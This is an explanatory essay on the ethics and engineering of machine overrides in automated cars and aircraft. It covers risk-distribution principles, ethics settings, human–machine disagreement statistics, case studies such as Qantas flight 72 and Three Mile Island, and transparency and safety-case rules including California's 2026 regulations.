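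An expert group appointed by the European Commission recommends in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) that no category of road user, such as cyclists or passengers, should face more risk from automated cars than from conventional driving. Less congestion or pollution would not make up for additional injuries. The requirement would apply to every new model and software update, so a company couldn't offset a dangerous model with its safer ones.

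The expert group also wanted automated cars to correct existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, cars could slow down near them or leave them more room, provided this doesn't increase the total harm to other groups. Suppose 10 cyclists and 2 car occupants now die for a given number of hours on the road. Halving both figures would help both groups in equal proportion, which is one way to read the German condition. The European recommendations would also allow a change that helped only cyclists, such as cutting their deaths to 3 while occupant deaths stayed at 2.

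For dilemmas, Bonnefon and colleagues propose judging the whole sequence of events, not just the final swerve. A car's behaviour is acceptable by default if it followed the principles on risk throughout and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. This avoids having to list the right outcome for every possible crash. It also focuses on ordinary decisions about speed and distance, which the manufacturer can control and an investigator can check.

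They also consider when a car should be allowed to break a traffic rule, for instance by mounting a kerb to let an ambulance through. Policymakers could change the rule, let the car break it with an explanation afterwards, or have the car hand the decision to a person. The last option is acceptable only if that person has enough time and information to decide responsibly. Germany and Britain have since passed laws that address some of these questions.

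### Who should choose the setting

Some writers would let passengers choose how their car divides risk. The philosopher Jason Millar argued in 2014 that people should have a say in their car's ethics, just as patients make life-and-death decisions about their own medical treatment. In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that passengers could turn from altruistic through impartial to egoistic, to change how much weight the car gave their own lives.

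This respects the freedom the German commission wanted to protect and would let the driver on the hillside decide beforehand whether to risk his life for the children. But the analogy with medicine is flawed, because a patient who refuses an operation bears the consequences, while a passenger who turns the knob to "egoistic" shifts risk onto people who never agreed to it. In a poll reported by Millar, 64% of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves.

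Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that letting passengers choose their own car's ethics settings would leave even selfish passengers worse off. As Bracanović summarises it in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, their argument treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by being selfish, but everyone does worse if all are selfish than if no one is. The table uses invented figures for one passenger's yearly risk of death, in chances per million, to show how this could work.

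| | Others choose impartial | Others choose selfish |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses impartial | 2 | 4 |
| She chooses selfish | 1 | 3 |

She lowers her own risk by choosing the selfish setting, whatever the others do. But if everybody reasons this way, everybody faces a risk of 3 instead of 2. Even people who would gladly choose the impartial setting may give up once they realise that others are taking advantage of them. Carmakers are unlikely to agree on a solution, because they compete worldwide and their customers want protection. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to impose one setting on all cars: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

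The argument depends on people being selfish when they choose, and the evidence for that is mixed. A 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people generally agreed everyone would be better off if cars minimised casualties, but had an incentive to ride in cars that protected them at all costs. A later representative survey in Germany, by a team including Sebastian Krügel, used interactive pictures of traffic situations in which manoeuvres carried different risks. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. Accepting slightly more risk is easier than agreeing to die, and it is much closer to the choices automated cars make every day. However, people may be less generous when paying for a car than when answering a survey.

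Even if Gogoll and Müller are right about selfishness, their argument doesn't require a single setting. The state could set a minimum level of protection for people outside the car and let passengers choose anything more generous. Someone travelling alone who wants her car to put her at more risk to protect a cyclist doesn't create a prisoner's dilemma. Their maxim also leaves hard questions open, including how to compare different people's lives. In the earlier example, it would presumably select manoeuvre B and put all the risk on the pedestrian.

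Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a selfish personal setting uses other people merely as a means to protect the passenger, and that a mandatory setting that sacrifices some people to save more also uses people merely as a means. He also rejects a referendum, because a majority can be wrong about a moral question. He adds that the mandatory setting might fail even by its own standard of reducing harm. If hospitals killed healthy visitors to supply organs for five dying patients, people would become afraid of hospitals, and he thinks cars programmed to sacrifice people could cause similar dread. He proposes giving cars no rule for choosing one life over another.

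A company can avoid deciding in advance how its cars distribute risk in rare dilemmas, but not in ordinary driving. A car overtaking a cyclist has to leave some gap, and a wider one may bring it closer to oncoming traffic. Krügel's team argues that simple rules such as braking can't avoid this trade-off, because a car distributes risk whether or not anyone programmed it to. A company that omits an ethics setting still chooses a gap, and outsiders will find it harder to learn why it chose that one.

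### Rules that people with different morals could accept

Citizens disagree about which moral theory is correct, so it is hard for the state to settle the question by adopting one. In a 2018 paper, Himmelreich wrote that "autonomous vehicles pose primarily a political problem, not a moral one", and that solving it takes a kind of compromise. The philosopher Geoff Keeling replied that a society might collectively choose an immoral rule, and that agreeing on it wouldn't make it acceptable.

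Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, look for a position between the two. They follow Rawls in holding that free societies will always contain reasonable people with incompatible religions and philosophies. Laws that affect basic rights, such as the right to life, should therefore rest on commitments they all share. Citizens would start from these commitments, compare them with their judgements about particular cases and with existing law, and revise whatever didn't fit until they had a coherent set of principles.

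People can agree on a rule without settling their deeper disagreement. For example, someone who wants to reduce total harm can support giving cyclists more room because cyclists suffer worse injuries than people in cars, while someone who cares more about fairness can support it because the car creates most of the danger.

The choice between A and B is harder, since the same two people might well disagree. Brändle and Schmidt accept that some societies will share too few principles to settle such questions. As a stopgap, they suggest holding automated cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers. This would work fairly well for overrides that stop people from breaking existing law, such as by running a red light. It would help less with setting a trigger threshold, because a legal duty to drive carefully doesn't specify whether a car should brake when the chance of a collision is 20% or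 60%. Courts judge a driver's emergency decisions afterwards, in light of the circumstances, and the German commission warned that such judgements can't easily be turned into instructions written beforehand.

### Conflicting opinions, coarse rules and dependence on manufacturers

It would be hard to set these numbers from public opinion. The Moral Machine, an online survey whose results Edmond Awad's team published in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a driverless car should spare. Preferences differed between groups of countries. For example, the preference for sparing the young over the old was weaker in a group that included many East Asian countries than elsewhere.

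This is less damaging than it may seem. Brändle and Schmidt treat such surveys as evidence about people's moral judgements and deny that a majority answer justifies a law. The German commission banned distinctions by age although many people would make them, much as courts protect unpopular defendants. Countries can also adopt different rules, as they already do for speed limits. Different national rules suit cars better than airliners, which cross several borders in a day and can encounter aircraft whose crews were trained under different rules, as happened at Überlingen.

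A rule written in advance will fit some cases badly. The German commission wanted cars to damage property before they injured people, but it recognised that hitting a road tanker could cause an oil spill and that damaging the wrong equipment could cut off a city's electricity. The commission kept the rule because it would work in most cases and engineers could implement it. A manufacturer's threshold has the same problem, since its engineers also choose it years before the emergency. The poor fit is therefore a better reason to let operators override the machine than to leave the rule to the manufacturer.

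However, public rules may be slower to change, and a bad one affects every manufacturer at once. European regulators dropped their ban on instinctive breakout from the autopilot only after the crash at Nagoya. A private company could have made the same mistake, but another might have chosen differently, and comparing the two could have revealed the problem sooner. Supporters of public rules therefore need to provide for regular revision, as the expert group does by asking for continuous monitoring of near-collisions as well as crashes.

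The most serious difficulty is that regulators learn much of what they know from the companies they regulate. Bonnefon and colleagues want policymakers to use manufacturers' data to decide when cars may break traffic rules, and to work with manufacturers on how to measure safety. They also warn that reliable statistics on deaths and injuries could take decades to gather, and that a company testing mostly in good weather can't fairly compare its record with that of people who drive in all conditions. As a remedy, they propose giving independent investigators and researchers access to data on collisions and near-collisions.

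Dividing the work would reduce this dependence. A public body could decide how much risk one person may impose on another, while manufacturers worked out which sensor readings meet that standard and proved it to independent reviewers. But the rule would still depend on the manufacturer's estimates of risk. Suppose the law required cars to keep the highest individual risk as low as possible, and a car's software underestimated every pedestrian's risk by half. If the software estimated the highest risk at 3% for manoeuvre A and 2.5% for manoeuvre B, it would apply the rule correctly by choosing B, but expose the pedestrian to a real risk of 5%.

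## How often each side is wrong, and whether anyone can tell in time

A car that underestimates the danger to pedestrians will misapply even a good public rule. Its driver might notice the mistake and correct it, but she might also override a car that was right. The four positions disagree about which is more common. Average safety records can't settle this because they consist almost entirely of decisions on which operator and machine would agree, so they provide little evidence about who is right when the two disagree.

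### Who is right in a disagreement

Suppose an operator and a machine each choose between braking and continuing, and only one choice is correct. The machine errs once in 1,000 decisions and the human once in 100, independently of each other. In 100,000 decisions, on average, only the machine will be wrong 99 times, only the human 999 times, and both once. They will disagree 1,098 times, and the machine will be right in 999 of those disagreements, or about 91%.

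The machine is wrong in 9% of its conflicts with operators. That is a good record, but much worse than its 0.1% error rate across all decisions, because conflicts include almost none of the easy cases.

The errors may not be independent, since fog can hide the road from both the camera and the driver. If half of the machine's 100 errors coincided with human ones, the machine would be right in 95% of conflicts, but only because the shared errors would cause crashes without producing a disagreement.

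Operators also tend to resist more when the machine is wrong. A driver who hasn't noticed a stopped lorry will usually be glad that the car is braking, while one who can see that the obstacle is a plastic bag may press the accelerator. The table uses the same error rates but counts only conflicts in which the operator persists after the machine acts.

| Operator resists when the machine is right | Operator resists when the machine is wrong | Machine is right in |
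|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 91% of conflicts |
| 50% of the time | 90% of the time | 85% |
| 10% of the time | 90% of the time | 53% |
| 5% of the time | 90% of the time | 36% |
| 90% of the time | 50% of the time | 95% |

A machine that is ten times as accurate as its operator can therefore be wrong in most of the cases where the operator resists it. This happens once operators are about ten times as likely to resist a wrong action as a right one. The last row describes the opposite case, in which people resist mainly out of panic or confusion.

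A machine's accuracy also varies with what is in front of it. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that in an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of more than 160,000 crashes, front crash prevention cut rear-end collisions with other passenger vehicles by 53% and with motorcycles by 41%. Designers who know where the sensors are weak have a reason to give the operator's judgement more weight there.

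### Why rare dangers produce false activations

Emergencies are so rare that most of a very accurate system's interventions can still be mistakes. Suppose danger arises once in 100,000 moments and the system detects 99% of cases. In a billion moments, it will respond correctly to 9,900 of 10,000 dangers. The number of mistaken interventions depends on how often it acts when nothing is wrong.

| False activations in safe moments | False activations in a billion moments | Share of all interventions that are mistaken |
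|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | About 100 | 1% |

Detecting more dangers hardly reduces the share of interventions that are mistaken. Even if the machine detected 99.9% of dangers, with a false-activation rate of 1 in 100,000, half of its interventions would still be mistaken.

The figures also depend on who is driving. With a careful driver who gets into danger only once in a million moments, the share of mistaken interventions by the best machine in the table rises to about 9%. Careful drivers may therefore be right to trust the brake less than other people do, and they also gain less from it.

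A system can be worth having even if most of its interventions are mistakes. If a needless stop does a thousandth of the harm of a collision, for example, automatic braking is worthwhile even when 99 out of 100 activations are false. But after that many needless stops, a driver may well press the accelerator when the braking is necessary.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, describes the fault. Two minutes after the fault began, the flight computers responded to false spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pushing the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

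The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first it had no effect. The pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, but according to FlightGlobal it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

The other two units worked correctly throughout, and the computers compared all three. When the computers detected a spike, they ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike arrived just as that period ended, they could accept it as genuine. Airbus's designers had planned for a unit that failed and stayed wrong, but had not fully considered one that kept switching between right and wrong values. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* records that the faulty unit also failed to mark its data as invalid.

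flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators as knowing of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The same kind of unit had failed in the same way on two other occasions without upsetting the aircraft. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit could not affect it. What set off the spikes remains unknown, according to Australian Aviation.

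A single event in 28 million hours is a poor basis for estimating a rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 5 million hours and one in a billion. Nobody knows how many stalls the same protection prevented in those hours, so we can't calculate what share of its interventions were mistaken.

### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators wrongly overrode an automatic safety system. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts that about two minutes into the accident, two backup pumps automatically began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. Within minutes the operators had cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage, even with a relief valve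 stuck open.

The operators drew the wrong conclusion from the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure with a cushion of steam. They had learned never to let it fill up with water ("go solid"), because they would then lose that control. The level was rising, so they believed there was too much water, but the pressure in the reactor was falling sharply, which did not fit that belief.

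*TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a blog post from Atomic Insights, argues that the operators' training called for cutting the flow. If so, it would be a mistake to blame one careless crew, and other crews with the same training would probably have done the same. Adding another operator to the control room would then have been a weak safeguard, because that person would have had the same wrong idea.

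Having time didn't help them either. The valve stayed open for more than two hours before anyone closed off the leak. The Qantas captain had less than two seconds. A rule that gives the machine authority when time is short and the human authority when there is plenty would have chosen the wrong side in both accidents. These are only two cases, both unusual, so the rule may still work well on average, but it needs some check on whether the party with authority has sound information.

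After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still let operators of similar plants cut the flow, but told them to wait until their instruments showed, among other things, that the water in the reactor was well below its boiling point. This meant operators had to check their belief against a second measurement before using their override.

### How quickly people can take over

Research on takeover times mostly uses driving simulators. The simulated car drives itself, then signals the driver to take over, and researchers time the driver's first response. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had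 already taken over once in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when holding a phone or looking away from the road.

At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds. Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most here. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton report that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when they had no deadline. At 70 miles an hour, a car would have travelled about 800 metres during the slowest takeover.

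Drivers can also take back the wheel before they are ready to drive well. Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings of five and seven seconds in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013). Drivers with less time decided faster but generally made worse decisions. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A driver who is handed control ten seconds before a hazard may therefore respond in time but still drive badly.

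Drivers in these experiments had an easier task than operators would in many real conflicts, because the car alerted them when it needed help. When a machine doesn't detect its own error, the operator has to notice it unaided. Trent Victor and colleagues studied this on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). After about half an hour of nearly faultless automated driving, the car failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object even though they were looking at it. The researchers had explained the system's limits and reminded drivers to watch the road, but many had apparently come to expect the car to deal with the object.

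That result is the most troubling for people who want the operator to serve as the final check. Monitoring a driver's eyes can confirm that she is looking at the danger, but not that she intends to act. Test tracks and simulators differ from real roads, where people may learn from a car's mistakes over months of use, or become more complacent if it makes none.

### False emergency braking

Needless braking is the machine error that most people are likely to encounter. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated it in several vehicle models. The rates below are the number of reports divided by the number of vehicles.

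| Models | Vehicles | Reports | Reports per 10,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Almost 3 million | 1,294 | About 4 | 31 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 16 | 3 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 9 | 4 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | About 25,900 | 373 | 0 |

The CR-V and Accord investigation reached its second stage, an engineering analysis, in 2024. The number of vehicles comes from Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*, and the complaints come from NHTSA. After adding other sources, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 incidents involving injury. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) opened an engineering analysis of the Insight and Passport. In both investigations, Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits.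 Many of those customers said dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal.

Tesla has by far the highest rate, but its cars also had a different problem from the others. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers Teslas that slowed suddenly while adaptive cruise control was on, which the agency treats as separate from emergency braking. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles an hour over one to three seconds, often on sunny roads with shadows. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the investigation in June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

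The Tesla file also shows how incomplete public complaints can be. The company held 25,731 reports, while drivers sent NHTSA 1,182, less than 5% of the total. The CR-V and Accord rate counts only complaints to NHTSA, so the true incident rate is probably much higher.

Hyundai's recall shows a manufacturer resetting the threshold for automatic braking. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), filed by Hyundai in May, the camera software was "conservatively tuned" and could brake earlier than drivers expected. Four of the cars were hit from behind, and four people were allegedly injured. The remedy is new software that better matches drivers' expectations about timing and distance. In at least some of these cases, the car may have detected a real vehicle ahead and braked earlier than the driver wanted. Whether that counts as a false activation depends on how early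 the system should brake, and braking later leaves less room to stop when a driver has failed to see the car in front.

A needless stop is more dangerous in a heavy truck. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that an NHTSA investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks, opened in 2023, has involved 24 crash reports, including 13 alleging an injury and one a death. Some trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Land Line reported in November 2026 that the investigation was still active. The magazine belongs to a truckers' association that is wary of mandatory emergency braking, but the counts come from NHTSA. Also in November 2026, Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks over a software fault that it estimated affected 0.1% of them. The software had lost a setting and treated the radar as further left than it was, so a truck could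 brake for slow vehicles in the next lane.

These rates are per vehicle, not per activation, so they don't show what share of interventions were mistaken. A model with many complaints might also have prevented many collisions. The crash studies discussed earlier suggest that emergency braking does far more good than harm, but a driver can't use them to judge whether to trust the system when it brakes for something she can't see.

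### Safeguards and the failures they miss

Engineers can design a machine to act only when two sensors agree. Like raising a threshold, this reduces false activations but increases missed dangers. Suppose a car has a camera and a radar whose errors are independent, and each detects 99% of dangers and gives a false signal once in 100,000 safe moments. If the car brakes only when both detect danger, false activations fall to one in 10 billion safe moments, but missed dangers rise from 1% to about 2%. If it brakes when either detects danger, it misses only one danger in 10,000, but false activations double to about one in 50,000 safe moments.

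It is hard to make redundant sensors independent of one another. In November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing away from Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position. Their readings matched, so the computers rejected the third sensor's reading, which was correct. The aircraft pitched down and lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control and eventually switched off the faulty inputs. The pilots and passengers were unhurt.

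A shared cause can account for most of the cases in which sensors fail together. If each of three sensors fails independently once in 1,000 flights, two or more will fail together about three times in a million flights. Suppose ice also disables two at once on ten flights in a million. Ice will then cause more than three-quarters of the double failures, so making each sensor more reliable in other ways will prevent few of them. Using different kinds of sensor helps, because cold that freezes a vane may not affect a radar. NHTSA noted that some of Tesla's data on sudden slowing was consistent with the company's change in mid-2021 from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone.

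Cross-checks can also compare a reading with what is physically plausible. An airliner cruising steadily is unlikely to reach an extreme angle of attack in a fraction of a second. But a filter designed for one pattern of failure can miss another, as happened on Qantas flight 72. A strict filter may also reject a real emergency because it looks unlikely. Comparing readings wouldn't have helped the Paccar trucks if both radars had used the same wrong setting. If a system has only two sensors and they disagree, as can happen on the revised 737 MAX, the computer can't tell which is wrong. It can switch itself off, but the pilots then lose its protection.

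Designers can also limit the damage from the machine's occasional errors. A car can brake gently at first, or only once for each obstacle. These limits are useful against errors that build up, such as the repeated nose-down commands on the original 737 MAX. They did little to protect people on the Qantas flight, where a single command lasting less than two seconds caused most of the injuries.

Limiting how hard a machine can intervene also has a drawback when the machine is right. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking. If designers allowed it only half that force, it would still be moving at about 35 kilometres an hour after 12 metres. Letting the driver cancel full braking instead avoids this problem, but it helps only if she is alert and right about the obstacle.

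None of these safeguards would have stopped the operators at Three Mile Island. A machine could require a second person's agreement before anyone switches off an emergency system. This would catch slips and impulsive decisions, but it would do less against a mistaken belief shared by the whole crew. An independent measurement would probably help more in that case than another opinion.

### The record that would settle it

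Neither complaint files nor the military's count of F-16 rescues shows how often each side is right in a conflict, because the complaint files mostly contain cases in which the machine seemed wrong and the rescue count contains only cases in which it seemed right. Finding out would require a log of every conflict, including what the sensors measured, what the machine estimated, what the operator commanded and what happened next. Someone independent of the manufacturer would then have to judge which side was right.

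A US study of heavy trucks came fairly close to measuring how often each side is wrong. Researchers followed 150 trucks with collision warnings and automatic braking for up to a year each, recording the road ahead and the driver's face. *Field Study of Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance System Performance* (2016) describes how they reviewed a sample of about 6,000 activations to judge whether the system was tracking a real object and whether the driver had to react at once. Some of the automatic braking was false, but it was much shorter on average than other automatic braking, according to a finding quoted in Transport Topics' *Collision Avoidance Systems Succeed in NHTSA Field Test*.

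The trucks covered over 3 million miles without a rear-end crash of the kind the systems are meant to prevent. This doesn't rule out a true rate of one crash per million miles, which would produce no crashes over that distance about 5% of the time. Conflicts are more common than crashes, so researchers could learn more in less time by logging them. With 100 conflicts, they could estimate how often the machine is right to within about six percentage points if the true figure were 91%. They would need a separate sample for night, snow or any other condition in which that figure might differ.

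Reviewers still can't tell from a log what would have happened if the other side had prevailed. When a car brakes and nothing hits it, they have to decide whether a collision was coming. They could reconstruct the event in a simulator, preferably without knowing which side won, so that the outcome doesn't bias them. Manufacturers can also run a new system in the background, recording when it would have braked while the driver stays in control. This reveals false activations safely, but not how drivers would react to being overruled.

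In November 2026, NHTSA began to ask the public and industry for some of this evidence, inviting them to submit data on false braking and its dangers (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

Collecting the record does little good if the people who collect it don't share it. In September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators also saw the pressuriser level rise and cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, so the reactor wasn't seriously damaged. The manufacturer and the regulator investigated, and an engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. Nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three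 Mile Island.

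## What passengers and regulators can be told about how a system judges risk

Like the Davis-Besse warning, information about a machine that can overrule people helps only if it reaches the right audience in a form they can use, and each audience wants different information.

Before using a system, operators need to know when it will act, what that will feel like and how to cancel it. The 737 MAX's pilots knew none of this about MCAS. Passengers can't correct the machine, so before a journey they mainly need to know what risk they are accepting. During the journey, they may want to know why the vehicle has just braked and how to reach someone who can help. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs the evidence behind the maker's claims, including the tests the system failed. An investigator needs a record of what the sensors measured and what the machine and the operator did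 in the last seconds before an accident.

No single document can suit regulators, drivers and pedestrians. A regulator can spend months on a file of several thousand pages, while a driver collecting a hire car has perhaps five minutes. Pedestrians also bear some of the risk, but they aren't given a manual or asked to sign anything.

### The IEEE 7001 standard

In 2021, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, approved IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. Alan Winfield, Serena Booth and colleagues, who helped write it, describe a draft in *IEEE P7001* (2021). They count information as transparent only if it is honest, relates to the causes of the system's behaviour, and comes in a form its audience can understand.

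The draft distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal disputes. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. The scale for users is as follows.

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Written information on how the system works, with example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training, for instance in a simulator |
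| 3 | On request, a brief and immediate explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what the system would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and circumstances |

Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard on a street that looks empty. At level 3, the passenger can press a button or ask aloud, and the car must give a short reason, such as "a cyclist was about to pull out". The car must therefore record what triggered the braking, and the engineers must ensure that the stated reason is the real cause. A program that composes a plausible reason afterwards would fail the honesty condition. Level 3 is little help to a driver with a second to decide whether to cancel the braking, because the explanation comes after the event. Level 2 would help her more, because it lets her practise beforehand.

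IEEE 7001 doesn't set one level of transparency for every system. A maker could offer investigators a high level and bystanders a low one, so a claim to follow the standard means little unless the maker states which group and level it refers to.

### How a safety case works

Regulators in several industries ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, explain that a safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence for each claim, and an argument that the evidence is good enough. Engineers can divide a large claim into smaller ones.

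One example is the claim that a car's automatic emergency brake does not create an unreasonable risk by braking when there is no danger. Part of the case for this claim might look like this, with invented figures.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Why the evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Needless braking is rare, at most 4 times per million kilometres | 120 cases in 40 million kilometres of recorded driving | The recordings cover the roads and weather in which owners will drive |
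| Needless braking seldom causes a crash | 2 of the 120 cases led to a collision from behind | Traffic behind the test cars kept its usual distance |
| The driver can cancel it quickly | 57 of 60 drivers did so within a second in a simulator | The simulator reproduces the force and surprise of real braking |

A reviewer will probably learn most from the last column. Even if the 120 cases were counted correctly, the claim could be false if most of the recordings came from dry motorways and the maker plans to sell the car in Norway. The third row is also doubtful, because people in a simulator expect something to happen. Writing the argument down exposes such assumptions. Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots would react to MCAS would have needed its own row, with evidence from crews facing several alarms at once.

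But a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, finished not long before, was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed it. The people preparing it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for 30 years. A maker that writes its own safety case has an incentive to favour supporting evidence, so somebody else has to look for signs that the system is unsafe.

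### Adding the ethical choices

An ordinary safety case can leave out who bears the remaining risk. British law requires operators of hazardous systems to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Menon and Alexander point out that several designs can meet this test while distributing the risk differently. One of their examples is the trade-off between missing real obstacles and braking for ones that aren't there.

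Menon and Alexander (2017), in *A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, use "risk profile" to mean a policy on trading one risk against another. Suppose pedestrians face 10 units of risk and passengers 4, and engineers can remove 6 units in all. If they remove 3 from each group, pedestrians are left with 7 and passengers with 1, which Menon and Alexander call fairness in improvement. If they remove all 6 from pedestrians, each group is left with 4, which is fairness in outcome. The total is 8 either way, so a maker that published only the total would not show how it had divided the reduction.

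Their remedy is a second document, an ethics assurance case, built like a safety case. The developers must

1. state the ethical principles that govern the vehicle's behaviour, and justify them;
2. turn the principles into a risk profile, and the profile into design requirements;
3. show by testing that the vehicle meets those requirements;
4. watch for behaviour that emerges after release and conflicts with the principles.

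For an emergency brake, the principle might be that pedestrians should not face more risk than the car's occupants. The developers would work out how early the car must brake to achieve this, test the timing, and check it again after a few thousand owners had driven the car through a winter. Anyone who disagreed could then say whether they objected to the principle or to the engineering.

The method doesn't determine which principle to use, and Menon and Alexander left testing it on a real vehicle for future work. They argue that developers must tell the public about these trade-offs. If a design puts passengers ahead of pedestrians, both groups should know, because nobody can consent to a risk they haven't heard of. They are right, but a pedestrian who knows that a car favours its occupants still can't avoid the risk if she has to cross the road. Publishing the rule helps her mainly by letting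 her complain to someone with the power to change it.

### What California's 2026 rules require

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made a safety case compulsory for companies that want to test or deploy automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. For years, federal regulators had only encouraged companies to assess themselves, and the companies mostly submitted general narratives, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

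California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as a company's argument that its system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Covington notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The company describes its evidence on functional safety, the safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. It must also cover a list of core topics, including how it tests for dangers it hasn't foreseen and how people interact with the vehicle.

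Even the regulator receives only a description of the company's evidence, because the full file may be "highly technical and voluminous", according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The section on system design also requires only "non-proprietary" aspects. A company might therefore describe its testing at length and leave out the rule by which the vehicle decides to brake. The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts, so how much it learns will depend on how often it uses these powers.

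The public learns much less than the regulator. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* doesn't require anyone to publish the safety case. If a system needs a person ready to take over, the company must put three things on a public website: how to tell that the system is on, the conditions it is designed for, and any further hazard information the company thinks necessary. Buyers get somewhat more, because their manual must explain how to switch the system on and off and how it will behave if a sensor is damaged. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* quotes the DMV's director as saying that the rules enhance transparency, but that is a fair description only of what companies must tell the DMV.

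The rules also don't cover most of the overrides discussed so far. They apply only to vehicles that can drive themselves without a person monitoring them, so California doesn't require a safety case for automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car.

### Recordings as evidence

Investigators can learn about a trigger rule from a good recording even if the maker never published it. After the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, the NTSB found from the recorded data that the system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, although it had first appeared that the car failed to notice her. The system never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and to a witness this delay would have looked the same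 as a failure to detect her. Because of the delay, the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

California requires automated vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a form that can't be altered, and the data must be kept for three years. The DMV can also ask for the braking and steering commands and for camera footage showing which objects the system was tracking. These records should usually be enough to distinguish a failure to detect something from a decision not to act.

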